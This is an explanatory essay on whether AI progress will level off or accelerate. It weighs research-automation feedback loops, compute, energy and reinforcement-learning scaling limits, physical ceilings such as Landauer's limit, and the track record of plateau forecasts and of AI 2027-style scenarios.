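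The model's average win rate also depends on how often people make bad decisions. If it wins 64% of the cases where the human went wrong and 20% of the others, it would win half of all cases only if the human had gone wrong in 68% of them. A laboratory can already benefit from using such a model for a second opinion, since it often improves on a bad decision. But a laboratory that let the model decide everything would lose many of its researchers' best decisions, which may account for most of the progress if a few good ideas matter far more than the rest.

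The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence against a ceiling at the current level, at least for catching mistakes. There is less evidence about strong moves. To show a ceiling there, Anthropic would have to find that the win rate stayed near 20% through several generations of models. The test is also limited, because a model can at most match a human who has already made the best possible move. People would need to pick out cases where a better move than the human's was available and see whether newer models found it.

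Models might also acquire judgement from practice. A model that runs thousands of small experiments and sees how each turns out gets a kind of training signal that few human researchers have had. This works well when an idea's value can be measured in an hour on a few chips, but badly when it appears only in a full-sized model, because nobody can afford to train thousands of those.

### Experiment compute

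Good judgement and computing power can partly replace each other. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a month and one in 20 yields an improvement, so it finds 50. It could find 100 by doubling its chips, or by choosing experiments so well that one in ten succeeds. If judgement stopped improving, progress could therefore continue for a while, but it would cost more because it would depend on buying more chips.

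One of the most important unknowns about the loop is how far extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Greenblatt's formula assumes they can do so fairly well. The table compares it with the kind of formula Demirer and colleagues applied to software production, using the same weights and a fixed amount of experiment compute. The second formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, chosen here for illustration.

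| Increase in research labour | Speed of progress, Greenblatt's formula | Speed of progress, harder to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 times |

In the right-hand column, the employees' claim of a 12-fold gain is consistent with METR's twofold speed-up, even if the surveys contain no exaggeration. On that reading, the loop would be weaker, because the laboratory would already have most of the benefit that extra labour can bring. Another hundredfold increase in the number of AI researchers would achieve almost nothing until more chips arrived.

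METR did not find a bottleneck in experiment compute, which counts against the right-hand column, but not decisively, because METR has doubts about its own finding. The next year should be more informative. If AI multiplied research labour several times more while experiment compute grew only slowly, the left-hand column predicts a large further acceleration and the right-hand column predicts hardly any. Anthropic is buying more chips at the same time, which will make the comparison less clear.

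Researchers can also get more out of their existing chips by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping unpromising runs early, and writing more efficient code, but each method has a limit. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one, and more efficient code helps only until it uses all of a chip's capacity.

### Losses at each step

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to building its own successors without setting off a runaway loop. In his account, friction at each step reduces the gain. An idea that makes a small model 10% better may make a large one only 4% better. A better large model may score well on research problems without being much more useful to a team of researchers. Agents also struggle to balance many goals, which adds to the friction because a finished model has to be good at many things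 at once.

Small losses compound quickly. If the loop has four steps and each passes on 90% of the gain, 66% survives. If each passes on 80%, only 41% does. Burtsev's model represents this surviving share as χ. Growth is self-sustaining only if the loop's strength is above 1. A loop whose strength would be 1.5 without losses drops to 0.98 in the first case and to about 0.6 in the second.

Losses that stay the same size weaken the feedback without creating a ceiling. Progress would come closer to a plateau only if the losses grew with each generation, for example because larger teams of agents spent more of their time duplicating each other's work.

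METR's estimate is a partial answer to Lambert. It is based on the scores of finished models, so it already includes the effect of losses at every earlier step. If most of the twofold speed-up came from AI, then AI sped up progress substantially in 2026 despite those losses. The losses could still keep the loop below the threshold, because a one-off doubling of the pace doesn't show that each generation will speed up the next by more.

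Companies can also add delays on purpose. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait matters more when generations follow one another quickly, since it slows a six-week cycle by a quarter but a six-month cycle by only about 7%. Amodei also postponed the start of the company's next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either delay.

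### Which ceilings would stall the loop

A ceiling on an AI ability matters for self-improvement only if that ability is needed to build better AI. AI research could continue despite ceilings in biology, weather forecasting, chess or most of law. If AI reached those ceilings while still getting better at AI research, anyone who judged progress by those fields would see a plateau well before self-improvement slowed.

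Coding matters especially to AI research because almost every AI experiment is a program. Models already write most of the code at Anthropic, so a limit on how much they can write would hardly matter now. If people could never fully trust that code, however, human review would remain a bottleneck for research indefinitely. A subtle bug in training code is also worse than a bug in an ordinary app, since it can spoil weeks of expensive computing before anyone notices.

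Research judgement is the most likely place for AI to hit a ceiling that would stall the loop. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test failed at judgement rather than engineering, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. Neither research judgement nor evaluation design is easy to check automatically. Agents with poor judgement would also waste scarce chips on ideas that a good researcher would have rejected.

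AI progress could continue even if the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research stalled. If choosing what to study took a tenth of all research effort and people always had to do it, Amdahl's law would still allow research to become almost ten times faster than without AI. Progress would stop accelerating but would continue at the higher speed as long as there were enough good ideas and chips. For progress to level off early, this faster, human-led research would also have to run out of improvements to find.

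## How much room is left in compute, chips and software

Companies can increase effective compute by buying more chips, designing better ones or writing better software. Progress would level off early only if growth from all three nearly stopped within a few years, and late only if at least some of them still had many orders of magnitude to go.

### Money and electricity

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Revenue is growing at a similar pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months.

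If OpenAI's spending kept tripling every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030, roughly the yearly output of Japan. No company could pay that unless AI had already transformed the economy, so growth in spending will probably slow by about 2030. *METR Time Horizons* makes the same point about the industry as a whole.

Electricity could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the energy efficiency of chips improves by only about 40% a year. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Because chips are also becoming more efficient, its computing power would still grow about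 3.5-fold a year.

Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says sites above one gigawatt usually take years. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. In posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch expected no data centre to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend by early 2028. Construction schedules alone would then make a chart of the largest sites look flat for a while.

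None of this rules out several more years of growth. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations (single additions or multiplications) would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chip production. The Decoder reports the study's power figures as 1 to 5 gigawatts for a run with a local supply and 2 to 45 gigawatts for one spread over many places. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also forecasts that current growth will last until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons growth could fall short.

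### Chips, memory and text

Chip production depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, which joins that memory to processors. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The lowest figure is about the number of workers in Britain.

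In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI considers a shortage of compute likely soon if trends continue, especially for agents that keep a lot of text in memory. Prices for the best models would rise, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. They might see less improvement for a while, although Epoch expects small models to catch up quickly with today's best. Genewein and colleagues describe a different hardware problem. As models grow, chips can spend more time moving data than calculating, so each additional chip adds less.

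Pretraining also needs high-quality text, which may run out later this decade. *Slowdown After 2028* cites limited text and slower growth in computing power as reasons to expect progress to slow after 2028.

Companies can use computing power to replace some of the text they train models on. A model can spend a long time on a problem, and developers can then train the next model to produce the best of those answers directly. Repeating this could supply data just beyond each model's current ability, if someone or something can recognise the better answers. Reinforcement learning also produces its own training data, but it uses a lot of computing power.

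### The one-off gain from reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that much of the recent progress came from a cheap expansion of reinforcement learning that companies can't repeat. He bases this on charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much for inference (letting the finished model think for longer) raised it from about 20% to 80%. At its slower rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much computing power to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

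The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining. By Ord's rough conversion, reinforcement learning alone would have to increase a millionfold to produce an equally large jump.

Such poor returns hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training a model. The table shows how that cost changes with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, with the cost of pretraining set to 1.

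| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply nearly all of that cost by a million. For xAI's Grok 4, it would require five new data centres for each of the 200,000 chips used in training, and five years of the world's electricity.

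In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, by Tremlett and Ord (2026), Ord predicted a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it cost as much as pretraining, and that companies could afford roughly another tenfold after that. He also thought new chips and bigger inference budgets would support test scores for a time. He expected extra computing power to contribute about half as much to progress as before, but accepted that a new training method could start another S-curve.

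The first part of Ord's prediction has happened. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. The slowdown he predicted should therefore begin to appear in models released in 2027.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the size of Ord's estimates because he read his slopes from a few points on charts whose computing axes had no numbers. It also cites a much smaller-scale study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100 and his factor of 1,000,000 to 1,000. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes a way to extrapolate learning curves from smaller amounts of computing power, so companies can test their own methods before paying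 for a full run.

Once a model has reached a given ability, the inference cost of that ability also falls quickly, by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year according to Epoch. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, another needed only 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that inference spending has risen partly because models now do bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. It concludes that most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable increases in inference.

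These replies weaken Ord's estimate of what more computing power can buy, but they don't affect the costs in the table.

### If spending stopped growing

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would remain fast even if investment in AI stopped growing as a share of the economy. Software would still become about three times as efficient each year and hardware about 1.4 times, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. That is about 60% of the pace that Genewein and colleagues estimate for today, so progress would slow but remain far from a plateau.

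But software has tripled in efficiency each year while researchers had more and more chips for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which more computing power also leads to better algorithms. It concludes that the exponential growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to that of computing power. If growth in computing power slowed from fourfold a year to 1.4-fold, the horizon's growth rate would fall to about a quarter of what it was. A horizon that had doubled every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, would then double every 29 months. METR's measurements are noisy enough that this could look like a plateau for several years.

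The model of Whitfill and colleagues excludes the possibility that software improves itself fast enough to set off an explosion, so it is most useful for a world where people still do much of the research when spending slows. If AI had taken over the research by then, the supply of researchers could keep growing on existing chips, and the more optimistic calculation would be closer to the truth. Limits on money and power are the most plausible cause of an early plateau, but only if they take effect before AI takes over the research and if software depends on new chips as heavily as this model assumes.

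### How much better software could get

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought estimate how far effective compute could rise without regulatory, financial or other human constraints. They describe the result as a rough research note.

Their estimate for software begins by comparing how efficiently people and a future AI model learn. They assume that the brain uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn over a lifetime. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 30 years to do that many, though estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude. They also assume that the future model, which they call GPT-6, will be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, which would mean training it with 10²⁹ operations. If each of its operations is as useful as one of the brain's, the model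 learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of 5 OOMs.

Davidson and colleagues expect software to go further, because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of the material they learn from could be better. Evolution also had to work by blind search within the limits of biology. They estimate that removing these handicaps would add 4 to 12 OOMs, for a total of 9 to 17, and use the midpoint of 13.

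The estimate may be too high because the figure of 10²⁴ leaves out the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which a baby's brain already contains. Engineers would have to find a substitute for that head start. But the estimate covers only training efficiency, so other software gains could raise it.

### Landauer's limit on chips

For chips, Davidson and colleagues measure how many operations a chip performs for each joule of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a minimum amount of heat:

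$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Ordinary arithmetic erases information. A chip that adds two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases 8 bits, and nobody can work out the original numbers from their sum. Davidson and colleagues round this up to ten erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³. That leaves room for about a three-millionfold improvement, or 6.5 OOMs, which they round down to 6.

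Epoch estimates that the current kind of chip could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. At the recent improvement rate of 40% a year, chips would reach that point in about 16 years and Landauer's limit in about 44. Reversible computers could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, because it applies only to erasing information, which they avoid.

### Energy for more chips

The last part of the estimate is the number of chips, which Davidson and colleagues treat as limited by the energy available to run them. AI chips used about 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when they wrote, and they suppose this share could rise 100-fold, to 10–30%. They estimate that solar power on Earth could increase humanity's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5 OOMs.

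Capturing all of the Sun's output from space would add about 9 more orders of magnitude (OOMs). As a check, the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and people use about 2 × 10¹³, a gap of 13 OOMs. The 100-fold rise in AI's share adds 2 more, for a total of 15, so the combined figure of 14 is slightly cautious.

| Source of growth | OOMs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 19 |
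| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| More chips, with all of the Sun's energy | 9 | 33 |

A month later, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put software at about 12 in its detailed estimate, although its summary still gave 13. Using 12 instead of 13 lowers every total by one.

### Testing the estimate

The two largest sources of growth rest on different kinds of evidence. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output, and Landauer's limit follows from thermodynamics. Ten erasures per operation is a rough engineering guess, but an error of a factor of three would change the result by only half an OOM. The 100-fold rise in AI's share of electricity and the use of solar power on Earth are judgements about what societies would accept. If "energy supply" means all the energy people use, a 3,000-fold increase would take about a third of the sunlight that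 reaches the planet.

The software estimate is almost entirely judgement. Its range of 9 to 17 OOMs is wider than the total gain estimated for better chips, and no experiment has shown that a learner much more efficient than the brain is possible. Without the extra 4 to 12 OOMs, the software estimate falls to 5.

Even those 5 depend on the assumed training run of 10²⁹ operations. That is about 200 times the largest published estimate for an existing model, which is about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the data centre at Abilene in Texas could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026, and that the computing power of frontier training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year. If that growth continued, a run of 10²⁹ would be possible in 2029.

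But AI might match the best people before then, with less computing power and better algorithms. The table shows how the estimate changes with the amount of training the first such AI needs. The third column adds 8 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, the midpoint of the range of 4 to 12. The last column adds 11 orders of magnitude for better chips and for more chips powered from Earth.

| Operations to train the first AI that matches top people | OOMs to match human efficiency | All software | Software and hardware |
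|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 | 10.7 | 21.7 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 | 11.6 | 22.6 |
| 10²⁹ | 5 | 13 | 24 |

Assuming a training run the size of Grok 4's lowers the first part of the software estimate from 5 OOMs to 2.7. This is a test of the assumption, not a forecast, because Grok 4 doesn't match the best people at everything. If a later model matched them with the same amount of computing power, human researchers would already have found the other 2.3 OOMs of software improvement, so AI could not find them again after taking over the research.

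The total of 24 also appears to count some growth twice. Going from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁹ would require better chips, more chips or longer runs. If the increase came from better chips and more of them, it would use up 2.3 of the 11 OOMs allowed for hardware, which Davidson and colleagues measured from the technology of early 2025. Subtracting 2.3 from 24 leaves 21.7, the same as in the top row. A consistent total from a 2025 starting point is therefore about 22 OOMs, or from about 18 to 26 given the range for software.

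### How fast AI could use up the room

Forethought puts the maximum speed of progress at about 100 times the recent pace, which would double effective compute roughly every day instead of every three months. The 13 orders of magnitude of room left in software equal 43 doublings, which would take about six weeks at that speed, compared with 27 years at today's threefold gain a year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has assumed a far higher limit. In one of its scenarios, the most advanced AI speeds up AI research a millionfold. If the doubling time shrank by the same factor, effective compute would double about every eight seconds. The two limits measure slightly different things, because research can speed up more than its results do. They would agree if each doubling had by then become 10,000 times harder. Otherwise at least one is badly wrong, and neither is based on observations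 of anything close to such speeds.

Forethought also considers a case in which software improves quickly for about three orders of magnitude and then slows, long before reaching its limit. Progress might speed up again later, once AI was designing better chips or robots were building more factories. New chips take many months to reach data centres and new factories take years to build, so the slow period could be long.

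### What ten more orders of magnitude would buy

All of these estimates measure effective compute, and ability may grow much more slowly. Suppose that some ability A rises with the logarithm of effective compute C:

$$A = a + b\log_{10} C$$

Here a and b are constants, so every tenfold increase in C adds b to A. Ten more OOMs add 10b. Whether that is a large gain or a modest one depends on how much a gain of b matters in practice, which can't be read from the equation.

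Researchers use several rules to convert compute into ability, and these rules give very different impressions. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord says that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Forethought estimates that its 13 orders of magnitude of software gains would produce about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or one for roughly every three orders of magnitude. Cunningham and Naam used the other two rules in the table for the ECI and the time horizon.

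| Measure | Rule | Effect of ten more OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting text | Halves with each millionfold increase | Falls to about a third |
| Jumps like GPT-3 to GPT-4 | One for about every 3 OOMs | About three |
| ECI | 15 points for each OOM | 150 points |
| Time horizon | Three doublings for each OOM | About a billion times as long |

The last row shows that at least one of these rules must eventually fail. Multiplying a 16-hour horizon by a billion gives about eight million years of full-time work. Nobody could time a person on such a task, and few such tasks may exist. Three more jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 are easier to imagine, but nobody knows whether they would be as useful as that one.

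Developers can also use effective compute to run more copies of a model instead of making each copy more capable. Genewein and colleagues calculate that a decade of growth at the current rate would multiply the number of copies developers could run by more than the world's population. Even if the only change were that costs fell fourfold a year, a conservative rate, a workload that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1,000 after ten years. Society could change enormously in that time even if the best model became no more capable.

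More computing power may also fail to make up for missing ideas. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but on text that contains only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. If today's models depend on human concepts in the same way, extra compute will mostly make them faster and better informed until they can form new concepts from observations of the world. They treat this as an open question.

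### Limits at any scale

Some limits would remain however much effective compute AI had. Besides Landauer's limit, Genewein and colleagues list Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation and the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold. Building anything would still take time, materials and energy.

Intelligence has a theoretical ceiling, at least under one definition. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a hypothetical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions that should bring the most reward. No agent can do better on average across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power.

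This ceiling is too far away to help predict when AI progress will level off. It limits how much any system can learn from a given amount of data, but not how little computing power the learning could take, which the 13 OOMs for software are meant to estimate. The simplest approximations of AIXI also need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence. With such methods, progress would become too expensive long before it reached the ceiling, so continued progress would depend on finding more efficient methods.

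## How plateau predictions have fared and what forecasters expect

None of the best-known predictions since 2022 that AI was about to level off has come true, although one was right about the training method it described. Forecasts of very fast progress have a mixed record. Several prominent forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, mostly because of METR's November report on Anthropic.

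### Three predictions of a plateau

In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an article in the magazine Nautilus, that larger models were getting better at predicting words, which isn't the same as understanding them, and that the field might already be close to diminishing returns. The same year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. About a year later, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about what happens to the object.

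Marcus's claim is harder to judge. Language models still make things up, which was one of his complaints, but progress didn't stop, even in work that needs long chains of reasoning. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

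More predictions of a plateau came in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. A month later OpenAI announced o3 and said it could solve about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, whereas earlier models had solved almost none. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning. On the day OpenAI announced o3, the Wall Street Journal published a story about delays to GPT-5.

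The 2024 reports were probably right that pretraining was leveling off. OpenAI's own figures show that its models hardly got better at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But pretraining is only one stage of training, and it was a mistake to infer from it that AI as a whole would level off.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many people. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Larger models no longer brought the big gains they once had, and he thought the training after pretraining was a weaker substitute.

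The disappointment with GPT-5 depended partly on which model it was compared with. Its time horizon of 137 minutes was at most about 50% longer than that of o3, which had come out four months earlier, but more than 20 times as long as GPT-4's. The apparent plateau was also short. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

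*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes faster progress than most of its team expected, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI automates all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, thought 2027 was the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028, and other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that about four in five plausible futures would be slower.

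In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to late 2028. Progress varied widely between measures, however. One critic in a discussion on Second Thoughts pointed out that AI was giving researchers only 17% of the predicted speed-up, while the leading companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level. Revenue later exceeded the prediction.

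By then, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier model, partly because it assumed that AI would help researchers less before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and how impressive Opus 4.6 was. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

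METR's report prompted a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use its figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Ryan Greenblatt also guessed too low. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

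AI's effect on research had been furthest behind the scenario and is now ahead of it. Either the acceleration was very abrupt, or at least one of the measurements is badly wrong. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's central estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration from all causes was only 1.3.

### How much the failures should count

If AI follows an S-curve, people who expect the plateau too soon will be wrong even if they understand why it will come. Someone who had predicted every year since 2022 that AI would level off within twelve months would have the same record of failure so far whether the plateau comes next year or in 2060.

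Computer processors' clock speeds rose for decades, then almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s, at around 4 gigahertz, because faster chips ran too hot. Nobody could have predicted when this would happen from the earlier trend alone. Chip makers then put several processors on each chip, so computing power kept growing, much as AI kept improving after pretraining slowed.

The years without a plateau are still some evidence that the yearly risk of one is low. AI would have had a 41% chance of going four years without levelling off if the yearly risk were 20%, and an 81% chance if it were 5%. Someone who considered these two risk levels equally likely in 2022 should now favour the lower one by about two to one.

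That shift is modest, and it doesn't affect the view that a plateau is most likely around 2030, when money and electricity may become scarce, because people who held that view already expected growth to continue until now.

The failed predictions are stronger evidence against particular arguments for a plateau. People who saw pretraining slow down in 2024 concluded that AI was slowing down, and they were wrong because developers had another method ready. Anyone who now makes the same argument about reinforcement learning needs to explain why nothing will replace it. But reasoning models are the only replacement of that size in the period, and one example is weak evidence that another will arrive in time.

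Two newer forecasts, Ord's and the one in *METR Time Horizons*, do give a mechanism and a date. Both predict that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies can't keep multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* still says the current rate suggests artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about three years. Even if progress slows after 2027, AI could become able to do AI research without human help before progress levels off.

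### Anthropic's three futures

In June 2026 Anthropic described three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could do most of AI development while people choose its direction, or AI could build its own successors. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading for automation under human direction, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If AI built its successors alone, the pace of progress would depend on computing power and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods.

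Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but describes several ways it could happen. More data and computing power may not give models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developers would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design that all current frontier models use. Chips or electricity could also run short, or a sudden shock could cut their supply.

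Its main reason for doubting a stall is that every ability it can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has followed the same rising curve, with no sign of a bend. This is weak evidence, because the lack of a bend rules out only a ceiling close to today's level.

Anthropic makes a better argument elsewhere in the same essay. Major ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work, so research could keep accelerating even if people always had to choose its direction. But the argument doesn't apply if routine improvements have run out and only a new idea would restart progress, which is one way Anthropic imagines a stall.

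### Two camps that explain away the same evidence

Other groups are less willing to choose a single forecast. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a range from a plateau to rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes similar disagreement at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every field, or slower progress that levels off with AI still behind people in at least some key areas.

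The forecasters often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Some imagined AI doing a growing share of research and making it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. In a less dramatic version, AI's share also grows, but the research improves AI too little to sustain the feedback loop, so AI levels off fairly early. Others expected the tasks AI can't do to limit the overall speed of research, as in Amdahl's law. People may also keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, in which case research could go very fast and still need people.

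Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. AI models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Some people thought this showed a lack of general intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools and expected rapid improvement once someone fixed them. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks could mean that AI will soon automate the rest, or only that companies have started with the tasks easiest to describe and check.

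Tests of AI research skills have a related problem. AI may show little measurable progress on the highest-level skills, setting a direction and running a whole research programme, until shortly before it can do everything. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly models advance from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing ideas, since the time between those steps may indicate roughly how far off the highest-level skills are.

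### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's report changed minds, at least among people who already took fast progress seriously. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

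They reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
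| Running the group's full model and keeping the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods rely on recent data from one company. An unusual year at Anthropic would skew several of their results at once. The simple extrapolations also assume that AI won't plateau before the milestone, since a straight line or an exponential can't level off. They show when AI would reach the milestone if recent trends continued, but they give no evidence about whether those trends will continue.

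Cotra (2026) gets an even earlier result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Because progress also comes from more training compute, she estimates that software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding those improvements, researchers would need to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the software speedup. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

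By the same reasoning, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old speed, because ideas get harder to find. If new models stopped adding to researchers' productivity, progress would slow down again, even if researchers kept all the help they already had.

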